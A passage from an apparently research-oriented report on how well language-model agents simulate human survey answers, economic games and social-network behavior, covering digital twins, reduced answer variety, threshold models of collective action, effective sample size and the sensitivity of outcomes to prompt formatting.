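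Even so, the correlation between the better-informed agents' effects and the real ones was 0.92. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five experiments. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

Some of the inflation comes from how researchers measure effects. They usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers. If a message moves both people and agents by 0.3 points, and the standard deviation is 1.5 among people but 0.75 among agents, the effect is 0.2 for people and 0.4 for agents. The agents' effect is twice as large only because their answers vary half as much. Park and colleagues found that better estimates of this spread explained part of the improvement in their better-informed agents.

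Their weakest experiment also illustrates the problem of false effects. People showed a nonsignificant difference of 0.04. Agents built from demographic facts showed a significant effect of 0.23, and agents built from survey answers showed a significant effect of 0.16 in the opposite direction. Agents built from interviews, with or without surveys, showed no significant effect.

Asking a model directly for the size of an effect seems to work better than simulating participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies, most of them randomized experiments, and asked how large each effect would be. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations on the 862 questions whose results came out after its training cutoff, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect of the other papers.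 Astra's forecasts were also close to the right scale, since a line fitted to the forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal.

Vivalt's studies and models differ from those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, so the comparison is rough. Still, her results suggest that a model can contain good information about how large effects usually are even if its simulated people don't react on that scale. A model making a forecast can allow for the many treatments that do nothing, whereas a simulated participant is given a message and asked about it, so it may respond to a message that a bored person would ignore. A direct forecast may be the better tool for estimating the average effect of a simple treatment, but it doesn't show the company how users would influence one another, which is the reason for building a society.

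### Predicting a particular person

For each participant, Park and colleagues built five agents from different information: demographic facts, a short self-description, survey answers, an interview, and the interview and survey answers together. Software conducted the interviews by voice, spending about two hours on each person's life story and views on society. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview and checked how often an agent gave exactly the same answer as its person on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also had participants play five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's own answers were.

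| Basis of the prediction | Same answer on the survey | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
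| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, agents with only demographic facts did barely better than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. This counts against simulated populations whose personas consist of an age, a job and a party. Adding the interview raised the score by about nine percentage points. Much of that gain remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, and agents still scored 67.1%. The interviews help partly because they contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough to infer the answer to about four in ten more.

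Researchers often divide an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. By this measure the best agents score 92% (72.8 / 79.5), while always giving the most common answer scores 75% (59.3 / 79.5). The earlier version of the study became known for a normalized score of 85%, which readers could easily mistake for the share of each person's distinctive traits that the agents had captured.

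The agents did no better in the economic games when they had more information. The games included the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or profit at the other's expense. No version of the agents predicted people's choices meaningfully better than using the average choice for everyone. Agents with survey answers, with or without the interview, tracked differences between players less well than agents with only demographic facts. All of them leaned too far toward the choice that earns the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake. This is the most worrying result in the study for anyone building a society of agents, because the games are the only tasks of this set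 in which one person's choice affects somebody else.

### The digital-twin megastudy

A digital twin is an agent built to answer as one particular person would. Companies sell digital twins for market research, and *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides public data for building them, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. In a first test on questions withheld from the twins, they were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

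In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited earlier participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or accept an algorithm in hiring. They also gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it respond to the new studies as that person's "digital twin". A twin's accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between its answers and the person's, with each gap divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

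The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for agents given demographic facts, 0.734 for agents given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Giving an agent 500 of a person's answers therefore barely improved accuracy over giving it a few demographic facts. The twins were slightly better at telling people apart, since the correlation across participants between twins and their humans averaged 0.20, against 0.145 for agents given demographic facts. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

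Peng and colleagues use an example to show how the correlation can improve when the accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Agents with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order.

The twins matched people's average answers better than their individual ones, but not well enough to replace a survey. Their averages differed from people's by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking only about ten people. Correlations were also lower for political questions and where people might want to make a good impression, and a simulated platform would have to reproduce political hostility under both conditions.

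The agents in Park and colleagues' study look much better than Peng and colleagues' twins, partly because the two teams tested different things. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard attitude survey, while Peng and colleagues used new studies, often on topics far from anything in the participants' earlier answers. The models also differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the questions.

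Peng and colleagues point out that researchers also differ in how they calculate correlations. They can check whether the agents put people in the right order on a single question, or whether an agent puts one person's answers to many questions in the right order. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two measures separately. The second is easier to do well on, because almost everyone trusts their family more than strangers, and a generic agent will get that right without any information about the person. Peng and colleagues note that the high correlations in the earlier interview study were of the second kind. The first kind matters more for choosing which users to put at the center of a simulated network.

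### A game in which the spread of answers is the finding

A simulation that gets the average right may still get the distribution of answers wrong. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) tested this with the 11–20 money-request game. Two players each request a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20.

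Requesting 20 guarantees 20. But a player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, which would earn 39. A player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on down, so the request shows roughly how many steps ahead someone is reasoning. No single request is always best. If everyone requested 17, it would pay to switch to 16. The expected payoff of requesting *x* is

$$x + 20 \cdot P(\text{the other player requests } x + 1)$$

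Game theory predicts that even perfectly calculating players will vary their requests, in proportions that make each request they use pay 20 on average. For 19 to pay 20, the other player must request 20 with probability 1/20. For 18 to pay 20, the other player must request 19 with probability 2/20. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 3/20 for 18, 4/20 for 17 and 5/20 for 16, which leaves 5/20 for 15.

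Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024 and compared the results with those of 108 people from the original experiment. A typical human player requests 17. The advanced models mostly requested 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, whose requests varied more than people's. All eight models' distributions of requests differed from the human one by more than chance could explain. Asking the models to reason step by step usually didn't help, and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human experimental data, also failed to match the human results. Only a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had trained on human results from the same game came close, and they doubt it would in other games.

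They also changed the rules so that a player requesting 20 would get the bonus if the other player requested 11. People then chose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. This seems a more serious failure than getting the original distribution of answers wrong, because most simulations are meant to show how behavior changes when the rules do.

Models can reproduce the result of a hypothesis test without matching the distribution of human answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) applied 11 models to nine laboratory experiments in operations management, which study decisions such as how much stock to order. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen reproduced the original hypothesis-test result in seven of the nine, but the models' answers did not follow the human distributions.

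### Why the results are compatible

Suppose ten people rate a political post from 1 to 7, and five choose 7 while five choose 1. If the ten agents simulating them all choose 4, their average is right, but their distribution is wrong and each agent is three points away from its person. Now suppose five agents choose 7 and five choose 1, but each agent gives the opposite rating from the person it represents. The average and the distribution both match, but every individual prediction is off by six points, the largest error the scale allows.

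GPT-4 can predict treatment effects well even though digital twins correlate only weakly with the people they simulate, because a treatment effect is a difference between averages. Averaging over a thousand participants mostly cancels out the differences between individuals, so a simulation can predict the effect without representing those differences. A digital twin has to reproduce them to match a particular person.

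A researcher should choose the test that fits the intended use. A campaign that wants to pick the best of six leaflets needs the right ranking, which correlation measures well. A health ministry deciding whether a leaflet is worth printing needs the size of its effect. A study of the 11–20 game needs the distribution of requests, because a player's best request depends on how often others make each one. An agent that negotiates on its owner's behalf must be accurate about that particular person. An agent society usually needs more than one of these kinds of accuracy, so the correlation from Ashokkumar and colleagues should not be its only justification.

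### Which results still hold for current models

Several of these studies used older models. The main *Nature* result and Cui and colleagues' figures of 76% and 47% come from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Yeykelis and colleagues used a version of Claude from June 2024. Gao and colleagues collected their main results between February and April 2024, so the exact requests in their game may not describe today's models.

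Retests on newer models have had mixed results. Peng and colleagues reran their twins on models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. The highest correlation in any version was 0.232. They had also found that their twins resembled a generic agent more than they resembled the people they simulated. Park and colleagues' results on Claude Opus 5.5 are more encouraging. Given a person's interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 matched that person 73% of the time and a generic agent 64% of the time. But it also exaggerated experimental effects and did poorly in the economic games.

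More capable models are not necessarily better at imitating people. In the money-request game, GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead than the weaker GPT-3.5. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a 2026 benchmark, Psych-201, on which post-training (further training in following instructions) made models from several families less like people. Developers train models to give good answers, which often differ from what a typical person would say. However, Vivalt's forecasts tended to improve with more capable models. Forecasting what people will do is closer to what developers train models to do.

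### From one answer to many rounds

An agent that answers single questions well may still behave unlike a person in a group. One reason is that small errors multiply when each response triggers others. Suppose every hostile comment on a platform reaches 20 users, and each of them posts a hostile reply with a probability of 5.25% if they are human and 4.75% if they are simulated. A test of single replies would show a difference of half a percentage point, which most researchers would count as a success. But each hostile comment leads, on average, to 1.05 new ones among people and 0.95 among agents. Starting from 100 hostile comments, after 50 rounds of replies the number per round would grow to about 1,150 among people and shrink to about eight among agents.

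Agents in a simulated society also face conditions that differ from those in which researchers tested them. In a survey experiment, every respondent reads the same fixed text, written by a person. In a society, most of what an agent reads after the first round was written by other agents. If that text is politer or more uniform than human writing, it is unlike anything in the tests, and nobody knows whether the agents still react as people would.

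In a simulated network, it also matters which agent gives which answer. Swapping two respondents' answers leaves a survey average unchanged, but swapping the opinions of a user with 50,000 followers and a user with 12 can change what people see across the whole platform. Digital twins whose answers correlate at 0.2 with those of their human counterparts will often make this kind of swap, even if the population's overall mix of opinions is right.

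Finally, people who interact repeatedly learn, hold grudges and build reputations, and a single answer provides very little evidence of this. If agents mostly request 19 in the money-request game, a person playing against them would soon notice and request 18. The agents might then move to 17, or they might keep requesting 19 and miss the bonus every time. Two models that make the same first request could behave very differently by the tenth round.

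## Why agents built on one model vary too little

A thousand people rating the same political post will probably use the whole scale, but a thousand agents that run on one language model tend to give similar ratings, even if each has a different persona. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) divides the standard deviation of agents' answers by that of people's answers to the same questions. The median ratio was 0.63 in the digital-twin megastudy, 0.58 in Twin-2K-500, 0.49 in a collection of 210 social science experiments and 0.99 in a survey on the 2016 US election. The last figure covers only four questions and comes from GPT-3, which dates from before developers routinely trained models to be assistants. That may be why its answers varied about as much as people's, but one small dataset is not enough to tell.

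The missing answers are often the extreme ones. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on a 2010 consumer experiment, never made public, in which Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models reproduced the differences between promotions reasonably well, but not how much people varied in the number of packs they bought, especially in the tails, where the heaviest buyers are. Obsessive posters on a social platform form a similar tail.

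Simulated opinions can also have a realistic overall spread but the wrong pattern. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographic profiles of real respondents to US surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the real one, while the spread within each party was only 41% to 91% of the human level. Opinions on unrelated matters, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people. Most real voters form their opinions issue by issue, and mainly the politically engaged are ideologically consistent, whereas almost all the simulated respondents were.

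The newest model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on all of these measures. It answered all of a persona's questions in one response, while the other models answered each question separately, and this difference in procedure may explain part of its consistency.

### Where the sameness comes from

All the agents in a typical simulation share one set of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Any difference between two agents must therefore come from their prompts or from the random draw of tokens. Two real pharmacists of the same age and party have had different parents, friends and illnesses. Two agents with the same persona and memory differ only by luck. (For companies' assistants that really do run on one model, this sameness is a fact about the population and no error at all.)

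Training narrows the answers further. Suppose that 60% of people would answer yes to some question and 40% no, and let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to yes. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text, and the average penalty that training tries to reduce is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. A model that predicted perfectly would preserve the minority. Developers then train the model toward responses that raters prefer. If 60% of raters prefer yes, the average reward is

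$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. In practice developers limit how far this stage can move the model, so minority answers become rarer without disappearing.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) attribute the lack of variety to the first stage of training, which they argue rewards a model for producing the likelier text. The calculation above suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, and their data suggest that preference training isn't either. They compared 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups with four models from 2023, collecting 100 free-text answers per group and question. Nearly every model's answers varied less than people's for nearly every group. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied especially little, with each set of 100 typically falling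 into only three of five possible categories. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralizing examples from its training data, also gave less varied answers than people did. This is not a clean test of preference training's effect, because the model was still a chatbot.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents often portray a group as outsiders imagine it. Text that mentions someone's identity is often written by somebody else, and people writing about their own lives seldom begin by stating their race or eyesight. The researchers asked people to answer questions as themselves and to imitate members of other groups. They compared the answers of four models with both sets of responses, using six measures of similarity. When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the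 members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

Personas usually contain too little information to prevent this. Ahn and colleagues separated lasting differences between people from passing ones using questions that the same people answered twice, about four weeks apart. Lasting differences made up 61.2% of the variation around each question's average. Of those 61.2 points, 6.4 came from some people giving higher answers in general, and the other 54.8 came from differences specific to each question. Someone may like jazz and hate cilantro, and their age, job and party are almost no help in predicting either. The model fills in what a persona leaves out with whatever is typical, and does so for every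 agent with a similar persona.

Having a language model write more of each persona can make a simulated population less accurate. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced about a million personas with six models. The simplest personas contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. Others added income and occupation, which a model chose from fixed lists, and then its free-text entries on politics and leisure. The fullest were life stories that a model wrote freely. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election on Llama 3.1 70B, the personas with only census facts came closest to the real result. As the share of model-written detail increased, the simulated electorate moved left, and with the life stories every state voted Democratic.

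The same drift appeared on topics unrelated to elections. Agents with more model-written detail were more likely to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap, polluting one. The life stories often used words like "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Although each persona looked different, the added details pushed nearly all of them in the same direction.

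### Why a correct average is not enough

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes a riot in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If all 100 people have a threshold of 50 instead, nobody riots, even though the average threshold is almost the same (50 rather than 49.5).

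Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition. A riot spreads to all *N* people only if, for every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1,

$$\text{number of people with threshold} \le L \;>\; L$$

In the first crowd, *L* + 1 people have a threshold of *L* or less, so the condition always holds. In the second crowd, it fails at once because nobody has a threshold of 0. But a small change can stop the riot in the first crowd too. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one person throws stones, even though the average threshold rises by just 0.01.

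The narrowing that Ahn and colleagues measured would be more than enough to prevent the riot. If the first crowd's average stayed at 49.5 but everyone's distance from it shrank to 63% of its original size, the figure for the digital-twin megastudy, the thresholds would run from about 18 to 81 and nobody would start. Even at 99%, the lowest threshold would be about 0.5, which is still too high for anyone to start. A simulation could thus match the average threshold exactly and still wrongly predict that no riot occurs.

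Granovetter's first crowd is unusually fragile because its thresholds are spaced so that every person is needed. He also considered bell-shaped distributions, which are similarly fragile within a certain range. When Macy and Evtushenko drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, about a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. Well outside that range, small differences in who is present matter much less.

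### A thousand copies are not a thousand observations

More agents do not make up for too little variety. An agent's error has one part that is its own, such as an unlucky draw, and another that it shares with every agent on the same model. If the model reads sarcasm as sincere praise, all thousand agents will do so. Averaging over many agents removes the first part and leaves the second untouched. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The variance of the average over *n* agents is then

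$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With independent agents it would be σ² divided by their number. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.1 (chosen only for illustration), the effective sample size is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Another thousand agents would raise it from 9.91 to 9.96. A researcher who treated the 1,000 agents as independent respondents would compute a margin of error about a tenth as wide as it should be.

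Agents that talk to one another may become dependent in a second way, because each carries traces of the others' messages. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of eight copies of one Qwen model. The copies differed only in which of two private briefings they received. In one scenario they were a committee dividing a $10 million community grant, and in the other they divided a $5 million budget for introducing AI at a company. Each briefing went to four agents, who talked only among themselves, in pairs, for 30 rounds. Before and after, every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Other groups received the same briefings but never talked.

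The agents that talked changed their answers more. Summed over five personality traits, the change was larger by 0.917 points in the first scenario (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in the second (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. In a further control, agents reasoned alone for the same number of rounds and model calls. They showed about three quarters of the extra change, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having a long history in the prompt, whether or not another agent contributed to it.

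The study's title claims more than this, since agents can change without becoming dependent on one another, just as eight people can each take up jogging separately. Dependence would raise the correlation between agents in the same run, but Zheng and colleagues found no increase. The correlations were −0.079 and 0.034 after interaction, against 0.129 and 0.043 without it. These estimates are rough because they rest on eight runs with interaction and five without. On the subject the agents had discussed, there was some sign of dependence, as the wording of agents in the same group of four converged over the rounds, while that of the solitary agents did not.

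They recommend treating each interacting population as one observation and calculating uncertainty across separate runs. This advice is sound, although the experiment gives it only modest support. Each run either produces a riot or doesn't, however large the crowd, so twenty runs of 50 agents provide more evidence about how often riots occur than one run of 1,000.

### Limiting claims to collective patterns

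*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* accepts low variety and proposes limiting what researchers claim. They should report the spread of behavior as well as the average, and check the spread more thoroughly when their question depends on differences between people. If the average is right but the spread is too small, they should claim only qualitative patterns in the group as a whole, not precise frequencies or accounts of individual agents. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may be of little use for understanding people.

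An experiment with GPT-4 is an example of where the proposal applies. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, the model's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers in between far less often than people did. A researcher could report where the peaks are but should not report how many players choose 40.

Granovetter's crowd is a harder test of the proposal. Whether a riot happens is a qualitative pattern in the group as a whole, and the crowd with identical thresholds has nearly the right average. A researcher who followed only the restriction on claims could therefore report, wrongly, that the crowd stays calm. The proposal's other rule prevents this mistake because it counts tipping points among the questions that need a realistic spread, so researchers have to apply that rule first. Schelling's segregation model passes it because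 clusters form even when every agent has the same tolerance.

Researchers often run a simulation because they don't know what drives the outcome, so they can't say beforehand how much variety it needs. They can get around this by widening and narrowing the differences between agents to see whether the conclusion changes. Few published studies come close to doing this. Of the 21 that the proposal reviews, nine asked questions that need a lot of variety, and only four of those checked both the average and the spread against human evidence.

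### Random variation and the right variation

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Wang and colleagues found that by a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was producing nonsense words, and the meanings of its answers still varied less than people's. Multiple-choice questions rule out nonsense words, but Bang and colleagues found that a higher temperature, instructions to avoid stereotypes and added life stories all weakened the exaggerated links between opinions mainly by making each agent answer more randomly. With these remedies, agents on a Qwen model were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. People switched sides on an issue 8.1% of the time, while the agents did so 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. A researcher surveying such agents before and after a campaign would see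 opinions shift even if the campaign had no effect.

Random variation also changes how a riot starts. Macy and Evtushenko replaced Granovetter's strict rule with a probability of joining:

$$P(\text{join}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m(T-L)}}$$

Here *T* is a person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already rioting, and a smaller *m* means more randomness. At the noisiest setting, *m* = 0.1, a person with threshold 50 has a 0.7% probability of rioting when nobody else is. In a crowd of 100 such people, fewer than one on average would be rioting at any moment, and the riot would not spread. But if thresholds are low, one random impulse can set off everyone, even when nobody has a threshold of 0. The simulated crowd would then riot as a real one might, but anybody could have started it. Police relying on the simulation would conclude that keeping a few known troublemakers away was not worthwhile, whereas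 in Granovetter's crowd removing one person can be enough to prevent a riot.

Fine-tuning on human data can add variation in the wrong places too. After Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers in the new studies rose from 63% of the human level to 93%. But Ahn and colleagues found that the model had become worse at predicting who would give which answer. The gap between its average answer to each question and the human average also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. In the collection of 210 experiments, fine-tuned models did much better than an untuned one on the studies used for training and about the same or worse on new ones. Fine-tuning may still be useful for simulating a situation that people have already been through, as it was for GPT-4o in the money-request game, but a new policy is by definition one they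 have not.

Richer personas help a little if the details come from real people. In the megastudy, GPT-4.1's answers accounted for 0.1% of the differences between participants with no information about them, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of earlier answers. An ordinary regression on the same records reached 9%, so the records contained information that the model did not use. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, because the regression also used other participants' answers to the same questions.

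Mixing several models reduces shared errors more than it adds variety. Suppose 1,000 agents run on five models, 200 on each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each model and none between models. The effective sample size rises from about 10 to about 48. Assuming no correlation between models is optimistic, because they learned from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes. When Li and colleagues had models answer for personas that other models had written, the skew remained. They found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right. A researcher could balance an electorate by adding it, but an agent's vote would then depend on which model it ran on and have little to do with its life story. According to the boundary proposal, mixed populations in games still concentrate on a few strategies.

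The most promising results come from giving agents realistic, lasting differences. Bang and colleagues assigned each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and some departures from its party's line, with more for personas who rarely follow politics. One persona, a strong Democrat, was somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate and noticeably more liberal on banks. The researchers drew these traits at random but kept them fixed, so that an agent would give much the same answer when asked again. They also adjusted the answers so that the mix within each party matched that of a separate group of people who had taken the same survey.

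They then measured how much the correlations among the agents' opinions differed from those among people's opinions. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on this measure. Agents with the new personas on the Qwen model differed from people by 1.68, while being 95% as consistent as people. Other types of persona, when made about equally consistent, differed by 2.24 to 2.54. Replacing the political traits with hobbies and daily routines raised the difference to 2.10, so the benefit didn't come from longer personas alone.

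The method worked less well on GPT-6.1-Sol, where just telling the model that people hold mixed views did better in one of two comparisons. The new personas also overreacted to news stories. The stories shifted real people's views on the related spending by about 0.10 standard deviations, but shifted the Qwen agents' views by 0.39 to 0.48, down from 0.64 with ordinary personas. And the researcher has to name every issue in advance, because a persona's independence on climate doesn't carry over to subjects that its description leaves out. This is manageable in a survey with fixed questions, but agents who talk for 30 rounds will soon reach a subject the researcher didn't list.

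## How prompt wording and choice of model change the outcome

The model receives every fact about an agent as text, and a researcher can write the same fact as a sentence, a bullet point or a table row. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that only restate what agents already knew from changes to the simulated society, such as giving users more friends who share their views. Restating a fact should not affect the result, but a change to the society may well do so, and researchers often run simulations to find out whether it does.

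Rewording a prompt can change the measured outcome a lot. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) checked language-model agents against a rule-based model in which each agent moves to the average opinion of the neighbors whose views are close enough to its own. Twenty agents running on Llama 2 had to do the same by reading posts and writing down their new opinion, which a separate prompt then turned into a number. Only this last prompt was reworded. One version asked whether the text favored a certain side and counted everything else as the other side, while the other version asked which of the two sides it favored. The share of opinions on the wrong side rose by 3 to 14 percentage points in three settings, and from 11.8% to 44.0% in a fourth. The agents may have written much the same opinions both times, since the rewording affected only the conversion into numbers, but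 a researcher who saw only the numbers would have concluded that many agents had changed sides.

### How a small difference grows

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, interaction can enlarge a small difference between agents. In Ye and colleagues' version, the two players choose at the same time. Both receive 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but over ten rounds two players who keep cooperating earn 30 points each, compared with 10 each if they keep defecting.

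Suppose each agent cooperates with probability *p* until one of them defects, after which both defect for good. An agent then cooperates in round *t* only if all 2(*t* − 1) earlier choices were cooperative and its own choice is too. Its expected rate of cooperation over ten rounds is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} p^{\,2t-1}$$

If one layout of the prompt gives *p* = 0.99 and another gives *p* = 0.90, the rates are 91% and 42%, so a 9-point difference in a single decision becomes a 49-point difference in the result. If the agents ignored each other's defections, the difference would stay at 9 points. Interaction can also hide a difference, for example when both layouts lead the agents to settle into cooperation.

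### One persona in three layouts

In May 2026 Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of this game, with 30 runs per condition. They gave each agent a persona with instructions to maximize its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent and stay competitive. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a two-column table. On GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 on DeepSeek V3.2.

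*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study from October, reports that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph and 23% with the list. The list also turns a description ("You are a strategic participant") into commands, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because the table contains nearly the same commands and agents with the table cooperated 97% of the time.

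The researchers also had single agents play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and one that copies the agent's last move. The table below shows how far each layout moved the cooperation rate from its level under the paragraph layout, in absolute percentage points. Figures for the programs are averages across all four.

| Model | List, against programs | List, against each other | Table, against programs | Table, against each other |
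|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Testing agents one at a time would have been misleading here. On GPT-5.2, the table looks like the riskier choice when agents face the programs. When agents face each other, the table makes almost no difference and the effect of the list nearly triples.

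Ye and colleagues attribute such differences to interaction, but their prompts allow another explanation. An agent facing a program was told that its opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while an agent facing another agent was told that its opponent was a model with the same kind of prompt. The second agent might cooperate more because, even before the first move, it expects a similar player to cooperate too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to keep that line of the prompt the same for both kinds of opponent.

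The game itself was also described in three ways. On GPT-5.2, a moral version that calls defecting "exploiting" the other person raised cooperation by 19 points over the standard version. A third version calls cooperating "safer" and defecting "riskier". This is false, since a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing, so this version changes the facts agents are given, not only the wording. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds moved cooperation on GPT-5.2 by about 6 points at most.

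Two GPT-5.2 agents each earned about 1.5 points less per round when the prompt used a list instead of a paragraph. Companies that let such agents negotiate with each other could lose money because of how a prompt is formatted.

### Layout effects in a social network

The second case in the May study is an echo chamber. Ye and colleagues put 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation into a follower network for 15 rounds. Active agents saw recent posts by their neighbors and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers recorded *S*, the share of reposts and replies that stayed within one camp, and compared it with *E*, the share expected if agents paid no attention to camps:

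$$r = \frac{S - E}{1 - E}$$

This measure is 0 when camps make no difference and 1 when agents interact only with their own side.

The researchers first varied how many neighbors started out with similar opinions. In the most mixed network, *r* was 0.142 and 46% of interactions stayed within a camp, compared with 0.287 and 54% in the least mixed. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation rather than opponents raised the within-camp share from 69% to 76%. These effects aren't flaws, because both changes alter the society itself, but they do mean that a claim such as "most interaction stays within a camp" holds only for certain networks.

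Other results changed from one study to the next. In May, doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised *r* by 0.030 on GPT-5.2, while making agents active more often had no detectable effect. In October, Ye and colleagues found that more frequent activity raised *r* in all four models, while the larger feed changed it by only 0.001 on GPT-5.2. The studies' different statistical tests can't explain why the estimated effect of the larger feed shrank. The social media company should be wary of choosing a feed based on one such simulation.

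The October study also tested persona layout in the network. When the researchers wrote personas as prose instead of bullet points, *r* fell by 0.194 on GPT-5.2, more than the difference between the most and least mixed networks in May. The agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but with prose personas they replied to or reposted the other camp more often. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, agents with prose personas did so less often.

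### When true facts make agents too partisan

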